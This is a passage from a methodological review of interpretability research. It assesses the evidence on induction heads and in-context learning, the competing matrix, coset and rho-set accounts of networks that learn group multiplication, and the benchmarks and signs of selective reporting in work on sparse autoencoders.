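Olsson and colleagues also rate the ablation evidence from small models with MLPs as "strong" for the weaker claim that the heads contribute something to in-context learning. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on the full-scale models because of the cost. Their evidence table is close to what a systematic review would produce, and it shows that the direct causal evidence came entirely from networks of one to six layers.

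The 34 models are also less independent than their number suggests. Each had one training run, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. For the large models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots across training, so changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. Outside researchers provided some independent support. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, and Tom Lieberum found likely ones in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

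After its abrupt rise, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, and the subtraction removes it. A meta-analysis using this difference as its outcome measure would therefore find little heterogeneity between models of very different ability.

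A model can even score higher by being worse at the start of a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a "looped" one, which has fewer parameters because it runs some of its layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more between early and late tokens but was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end.

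### The same ablations with two outcome measures

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean that a model can do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this meaning but chose the token-loss difference as the more general measure. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four from GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

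They also tested a rival explanation, function-vector (FV) heads, which carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. To score a head, they averaged its output over ordinary prompts for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and inserted the average output. The head's FV score is how much this insertion helps the model give the right answer.

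Induction heads and FV heads are mostly different heads. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated, and a typical FV head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore remove many FV heads too.

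Yin and Steinhardt ablated 1–20% of the attention heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating FV heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models. When they left the top 2% of FV heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

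The order reversed when the outcome was the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating FV heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Both comparisons used the same networks and ablation method, so differences between models cannot explain the reversal.

Yin and Steinhardt's results appear to contradict *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). In that study, ablating a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32% and nearly eliminated the benefit of examples on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that earlier ablations of this kind also removed heads that worked partly as FV heads. That is plausible, but their 12 models include neither of these two, and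 the tasks also differ. Testing the explanation would require applying one study's method to the other's models.

### Training a model not to copy

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but induction heads could also matter by helping other mechanisms develop during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads began as induction heads, but no FV heads became induction heads.

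Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same data. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7% of the total), so training did little to reward copying. This model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In a shorter run, ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

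The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the modified one 19.5%. But in some of these tasks, the right answer happened to appear among the examples. Without such examples, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the modified model's rose to 22.1%. The result reversed on three tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7% and the modified one rose from 9.4% to 18.1%.

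The modified model seemed to get worse at in-context learning during training, as measured by the token-loss difference. However, the two models did not differ significantly when the measure included only positions that copying could not predict. So the usual version of the measure mostly reflects copying, which would explain why it makes induction heads look so important.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from examples without strong induction heads, but the main comparison has only one training run per condition, and accuracy was low throughout. The modified model still had some induction heads, so the experiment does not show that they are unnecessary.

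### What a review could pool

The literature on induction heads contains at least three separate claims: that models have such heads, that the heads copy repeated text, and that they cause in-context learning. The table shows how much the results depend on which claim a study tests.

| Source | Intervention | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Ablate induction heads in small attention-only models | Token-loss difference | Almost all of it disappears |
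| Crosbie and Shutova | Ablate induction heads in two large models | Abstract pattern tasks | Down by up to about 32% |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Ablate induction heads, keep top FV heads | Accuracy on 19 tasks | Like random heads above 1 billion parameters |
| Şahin and colleagues | Remove the incentive to copy in training | Repeating random tokens | 66% lower |
| Şahin and colleagues | The same | Accuracy on 34 tasks with new answers | 19.5%, against 20.6% |

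A reviewer could now pool the highest prefix-matching score from each model if someone recalculated the scores on the same test sequence, but the result would not be very informative because the known scores are already close to the maximum. The share of models with induction heads is also easy to calculate. If 40 independently sampled models all had them, the 95% upper limit on the share without them would be about 7%, but models from the same family are not independent.

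**Copying.** This claim is the best candidate for a meta-analysis. On random tokens, a model can only predict the second copy better than the first by using the context, so the fall in loss between the copies, $G$, measures copying directly. A suitable effect size would be

$$E = \frac{G_{\text{random}} - G_{\text{induction}}}{G_{\text{intact}}}$$

where the subscripts show whether researchers have ablated random heads, the same number of induction heads, or nothing. If $G$ were 10 nats in the intact model, 9.5 without some random heads and 4 without the induction heads, $E$ would be 0.55. The random heads should come from the same layers, and every model should lose the same share of its heads.

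Existing papers rarely report results this comparable. *Reading Without a Reader* ablated each model's top induction head and compared the effect on a copying task with that of ablating 24 random heads. It reports z-scores of 9.57 for OPT-125M, 4.25 for Pythia-160M and 2.07 for Pythia-410M, and weak or non-significant effects in GPT-2 models. But a z-score divides the effect by the spread among random heads in that model, so a high score can mean either that the effect is large or that the random heads' effects vary unusually little. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) switched off 16 induction heads in a Pythia model. The model's accuracy on combinations already shown in the prompt fell from 0.66 to 0.26 in one test and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. These figures are easier to interpret, but they come from a single model.

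$E$ would also separate copying from the presence of induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes models with a built-in copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models, even though they had only four induction heads and the ordinary models had 13–15.

A reviewer should not average the token-loss difference with few-shot accuracy, because these two measures of in-context learning depend on different heads. A separate meta-analysis of the token-loss difference could distinguish copyable from non-copyable positions, and one of few-shot accuracy could record how each study treated function-vector (FV) heads. Yin and Steinhardt's study of 12 models would be the natural starting point for few-shot accuracy. It plots the ablation effects as curves without tabulating them, but its code is public, so a reviewer could rerun it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025)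 reports results in a useful format, as the percentage change from each model's intact score after ablating induction heads and after ablating the same number of random heads.

Even if studies measured the same outcome, the effect of ablating induction heads would still differ between models. Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same text in the same order: an ordinary model, a looped model, and a grown model, which started shallow and gained layers by duplication during training. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. A meta-analysis of few-shot results would therefore need to include training method as a moderator, but three models are too few to estimate its effect.

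## Two conflicting accounts of how networks learn group multiplication

Disputes about induction heads are mostly about how much the heads matter, and for which outcome. Papers can also disagree about what the same parts of a network compute. Averaging their results cannot settle the second kind of disagreement, because papers with incompatible explanations may report almost identical scores.

The best-documented case concerns small networks that learn group multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks in terms of matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and rejected that explanation.

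### The multiplication table

A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The main example in these papers is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the order usually matters. The multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Stander and colleagues trained each network on 40% of them, and the network learned to fill in the rest.

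The network has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons for S5. For inputs $x$ and $y$, its score for a possible answer $z$ is

$$f(z \mid x,y) = w(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

Neuron $i$ looks up one number for each input, adds them, and replaces a negative sum with zero (the ReLU function). The result raises or lowers each answer's score, and $w(z)$ is a constant for answer $z$. For each neuron, $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ are lists of 120 numbers, one per rearrangement. The two explanations are competing claims about the patterns in these lists.

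### The case for matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations. One is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Another, the "standard" representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

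Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply by the matrix of the inverse of $c$ and take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which results when $c = ab$.

In their main S5 network, the traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only this approximation lowered the loss by 70%. The input weights lay almost entirely in the 17 directions, out of 120, that these two representations span. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard representation of $ab$ raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that random guessing would give.

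Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns across seven groups and two architectures, but the representations each network used varied with the random seed. They concluded that networks share a general algorithm but not specific circuits.

### The case for cosets

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the object in position 5 where it is. The cosets of a subgroup are equal-sized sets that divide the whole group. The subgroup of 24 rearrangements has five left cosets, one for each position where the object from position 5 can end up.

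Stander and colleagues argue that neurons test whether the answer belongs to a particular coset. One of their examples tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from position 5 to position 1, using these values:

| Intermediate position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first rearrangement moves 5 to this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if the second rearrangement moves this position to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

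The two values cancel only if the intermediate position is the same in both rows. If the first rearrangement moves the object from 5 to 2 and the second moves it from 2 to 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. Because the ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the answer cannot be in that coset. Tests for all 25 pairs of starting and final positions identify every rearrangement.

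The researchers trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. Over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the neurons without this pattern did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and accuracy was still 98–99% in the other two.

Stander and colleagues also argued that much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. For the standard representation of S5, the trace in step 3 equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. A network that only counted shared cosets would therefore produce scores that followed the traces perfectly. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except in the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

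Lan and colleagues call the two papers incomparable because of their methods. But Stander and colleagues say their experimental setup is identical to the earlier paper's. The papers differ in their analysis of the networks, so a reviewer who excluded the pair as incomparable would miss a real conflict.

### How the two patterns fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that produces both patterns. The matrices of a representation can permute a finite set of vectors among themselves, and Wu and colleagues call such a set a $\rho$-set. For example, the standard representation of S5 permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions just as the group rearranges five objects.

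In their account, each neuron uses two vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the set, and a fixed vector $a$ that all the neurons in a circuit share. Its lists of numbers are, up to scaling,

$$l(x) = b^{\top}\rho(x)a, \qquad r(y) = -a^{\top}\rho(y)b', \qquad u(z) = -b^{\top}\rho(z)b'$$

The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors, and their total contribution simplifies to

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

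For the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the identity, so each term contains the ordinary product of $b$ and $b'$. That product is largest when the vectors are the same, but then the ReLU factor is zero. The remaining products are low, and the minus sign turns them into a high score. A wrong answer can move one vector onto another, which makes a product large and lowers the score. Wu and colleagues proved that the right answer gets the highest score for some representations, including the standard one.

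This account is consistent with both papers' observations about individual neurons. A list of inputs based on a $\rho$-set comes from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The list is also constant on cosets, because every rearrangement in a coset moves the chosen vector to the same place. Conversely, any list with both properties comes from a $\rho$-set.

Wu and colleagues reject both earlier explanations as incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how adding numbers and applying a ReLU could multiply matrices. The coset account allowed many sets of values that cancel at the right moment, but did not specify which the network used. It also left out the constants $w(z)$ and did not explain why each neuron used only one representation.

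The new account also helps explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. In 50 runs on S5, Chughtai and colleagues had found the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension. The smallest $\rho$-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest $\rho$-set gives the same order as ranking them by frequency. But they noticed this after seeing the frequencies, and three of the representations were about equally common. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representation as an open problem.

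### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network from the real network's weights.
2. Calculate how far the idealized network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
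4. Count the input pairs for which the lead in step 2 exceeds the limit in step 3. The real network must get these right.

The program checks the explanation against the real weights, so a false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. If the explanation fits badly, the limit in step 3 is large and the guaranteed accuracy is low. A good explanation also saves time. Under the $\rho$-set account, for example, symmetry makes the lead the same for every input, so one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs.

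The table shows the results for 100 networks trained on S5.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| $\rho$-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

Almost no individual network had a guarantee near the 50.4% average. Roughly half were near 100% and the rest were near zero. Inspection showed that the explanation did not hold in 45 networks, either because the vector $a$ varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing. The other 55 averaged 91.7%. The time excludes finding the $\rho$-sets, which the researchers repeated several times for each network, keeping the best result.

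The 0% for cosets does not prove that the coset account is false, because the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation does not specify. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too strict. They report no separate figure for the matrix account. All 100 networks showed both of the earlier patterns, including the 45 that the new account fails to explain.

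Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, this time on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
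|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had considered this strange result evidence for cosets, but it cannot be specific to cosets if it also occurs in a network without usable ones.

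### What a vote count or an average would conclude

Suppose a reviewer had only the first two papers. Counting votes would give a different answer depending on the question:

- **Which algorithm do the networks use?** One paper supports matrices and the other cosets, so the vote is tied.
- **Which algorithm has support from more networks?** Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks. Chughtai and colleagues studied 56 across the seven groups and ran 50 seeds on S5, so cosets would win by about two to one.
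- **Do the weights concentrate on irreducible representations?** Both papers found that they do, so matrices would win by two to nothing.

None of these votes could have produced the $\rho$-set account, because neither paper had proposed it. Counting networks is especially misleading here because Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined, so each paper would probably have found its own pattern in the other's networks.

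Averaging the two papers' faithfulness scores would suggest that the papers agree. Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit cosets, and their networks kept an average accuracy of 99.98%. Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of their main network's output scores that their explanation predicted, and the loss was too low for even one answer to be wrong. Both explanations would score about 1 on a faithfulness scale, with almost no heterogeneity.

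Comparing lists of components would not reveal the conflict either, because both circuits are essentially the whole hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues assigned 126 of their main network's 128 neurons to a representation, and the other two were never active. Stander and colleagues classified nearly all neurons as coset neurons. A high score therefore shows that those neurons matter, but not what they compute.

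### Predictions that separate the explanations

A reviewer would notice this conflict only by recording what each explanation predicts, whether the other predicts the same thing, and whether anyone has tested the predictions that differ.

| Prediction | Matrices | Cosets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the traces | Yes | Yes | Found, but cannot separate the accounts |
| Each neuron uses one irreducible representation | Yes | Not explained | Found in all three papers |
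| Neuron inputs are constant on cosets | Not predicted | Yes | Found by Stander and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues |
| The absolute value works better than the ReLU | Not predicted | Yes | Found, but also where cosets cannot apply |
| The hidden layer multiplies matrices | Yes | No | Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product; Stander and colleagues found no evidence of multiplication |

The second and third rows would have been the best clue that both accounts were incomplete, since each row contains a finding that one of the accounts does not explain. The claims in the last row directly contradict each other, although they may have meant different things. Recovering a matrix product from the hidden layer does not show that the network calculates it in a separate step.

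A reviewer should also check whether a test covers the cases on which the explanations disagree. An undated forum post, *How a network learns a finite group*, compares networks trained on two groups of order 104 that have identical traces but different subgroups. It reports that the networks' internal activations contain no information about cosets beyond what their representations supply. But the test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. Apart from the sign neurons, Stander and colleagues' circuits use subgroups that are not normal, so most of their account remains untested by this comparison.

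The same post illustrates another problem with counting votes. It reports that the two groups differ significantly in how much the full matrices explain beyond their traces (0.063 against 0.038, p = 0.0019, with 105 matched seeds). *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, apparently an earlier write-up of the same project, calls this comparison "a real null", with averages of 0.074 and 0.055 and p = 0.25 from 27 seeds. A vote count would record one positive and one negative result, although the estimated difference only changed from 0.019 to 0.025.

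Some conflicts also depend on the level of detail. Researchers had described two circuits for modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza", as different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract procedure despite their low-level differences. Both descriptions may be right, but a reviewer who recorded only "same algorithm" or "different algorithm" would see a contradiction.

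If an explanation is precise enough to check in each network, a review can pool the share of networks in which it holds. The $\rho$-set account held in 55% of networks on S5, 52% on S4 (the rearrangements of four objects) and 22% on A5 (the even rearrangements of five). An ordinary meta-analysis of proportions could combine these figures, with the group as a moderator. Extending the guarantees to language models would be much harder, because the proofs rely on a task with a complete mathematical description and a network with one hidden layer.

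## Sparse autoencoders and the signs of selective reporting

A meta-analysis can only include results that someone has reported. If researchers publish a method's successes and leave out its failures, the pooled estimate will be too high, however carefully the reviewer weights the studies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good place to look for this problem, because the first papers about them were enthusiastic and many results since 2025 have been negative.

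### Training a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. An SAE is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one layer of a language model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

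$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is how active that feature is. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective:

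$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from few features. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, have 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

This objective doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Usually a language model writes a description of the feature from the texts that activate it most. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the accuracy of those predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

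*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the early claim in its title. According to Korznikov and colleagues, this paper and one by Bricken and colleagues found features in small transformers for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers soon scaled the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

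Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs also find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
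- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 features sampled from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the randomized ones.

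In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. In the randomized models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing, so a high score is weak evidence of a learned computation.

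Bricken and colleagues tested for this possibility in 2023 by comparing trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues report that the scores separated the two well, but the separation was weaker in larger models.

### Simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with methods that need less compute at detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection built by Google DeepMind.

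The detection score is the chance that a text that contains the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
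| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

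The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their features had automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often shallow. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the best method, but it did not improve steering (last row).

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels by matching Gemma Scope features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This is good evidence that the labels were part of the problem. But the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, perhaps because the new labels were simpler,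 and LoRA might have too if anyone had rerun it. The two papers also measure different things, since AxBench sampled concepts from the SAEs' whole list of labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that had a well-matched feature.

Other teams compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property directly from a model's activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also looked at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, and found that simple baselines did about as well. The two teams share two members, so their findings are not independent.

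### Near-random features and noisy benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B.

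| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The researchers conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a new direction, and the encoder trains freely. The two stricter baselines were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but completely random directions predicted concepts as well as learned ones did. With tens of thousands of features to choose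 from, one will probably correlate with any given concept.

They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE evaluations. He scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real:

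$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept prediction, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Concept prediction, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Fact editing, success at changing the target | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
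| Targeted probe perturbation, top 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important for recognizing one category and checks whether this harms recognition of that category more than others. When Chanin removed the top 500 features instead of 50, scores on this metric and a related one, spurious correlation removal, fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

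He then trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.08.

This makes it easy for researchers to find a favourable result without doing anything dishonest. Suppose a new variant is exactly as good as three rivals, and someone tests all four on six unrelated metrics. The new variant has a one in four chance of scoring best on each metric, so it will win at least one 82% of the time.

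### Where SAEs help

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give a more positive picture in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They collected 199 records up to October 2026 and included 138 studies, 119 of them dated 2025 or 2026. They recommend starting with an ordinary probe when detecting a known concept, and comparing SAEs with plain activation directions when controlling a model's output. SAEs are more attractive for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for and want features they can reuse across many questions.

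The survey also shows how positive and negative results can both be right. In one study, removing features for a text's language improved multilingual search. In another, an SAE-based method for making a model answer in a chosen language scored 42.3, while a plain difference in means scored 84.5. Some successes depend on information that would not be available in practice. For example, one method for repairing answers spoiled by a misleading document used the known correct answer to decide what to edit.

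In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argue for going back to neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

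If they are right, a reviewer would extract different data. An SAE feature exists only relative to one trained SAE, so a review has to record the SAE's design, size, sparsity and training data as well as the language model. A neuron is part of the model itself, so two teams studying the same model can refer to the same neuron. This would make studies of one model easier to combine, but neurons in different models would still need matching. The 95% cannot be compared directly with SAE scores near 90%, because the tests used different passages and models.

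### Statistical tests for missing studies

Medical reviewers use a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error, to look for unpublished results. Large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results were never published, one corner of the funnel is empty.

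Egger's test turns this into a regression:

$$\frac{Y_i}{SE_i} = a + b\,\frac{1}{SE_i} + e_i$$

Without bias, the intercept $a$ should be close to zero and the slope $b$ estimates the effect. If a treatment does nothing and journals publish only significantly positive results, the published ratios of effect to standard error will average about 2.3 at every study size, so the intercept will be about 2.3 and the slope about zero.

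A p-curve uses only the significant p-values. If there is no real effect, they spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If there is a real effect and the studies have 80% power, about three quarters do. A pile-up just under 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results became significant.

These methods need standard errors or p-values, which many interpretability papers do not report. Even Korznikov and colleagues, who repeated several of their tests with three seeds, report interpretability scores from a single run.

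Reporting them would not be enough to detect selective reporting. In medicine, a study is often small because it could not recruit many patients, and its weak result is easy to leave unpublished. In interpretability, precision depends mostly on how many prompts someone chose to run, which has little to do with whether a result was worth publishing. With large prompt sets, the points on a funnel plot would sit in a narrow band at the top, and their horizontal spread would come from real differences between models and methods. The p-curve would look like evidence of real effects only because, with enough prompts, almost any difference from chance has a tiny p-value, including one that a random network would also produce.

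### Counting what other fields leave out

Selective reporting is easier to detect when someone knows which studies were carried out. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several examples. Franco and colleagues followed social-science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results. Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The main finding was positive in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, but selective reporting very likely explains much of it.

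A review by McGreivy and Hakim is closer to interpretability, since it covers computer experiments that are easy to repeat. They examined 82 papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of the papers making that claim (about 60) relied on a weak baseline, such as a slow or outdated solver.

The psychology comparison can't be repeated for interpretability, because the field has no group of studies whose publication did not depend on the outcome. The fluid-flow comparison requires only published papers and someone who knows what a strong baseline looks like. No one appears to have done the same count for SAEs, but it would be feasible, since Lamsiyah and colleagues keep a public register of their 138 studies with a field for the comparison method.

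### The dead salmon and the random network

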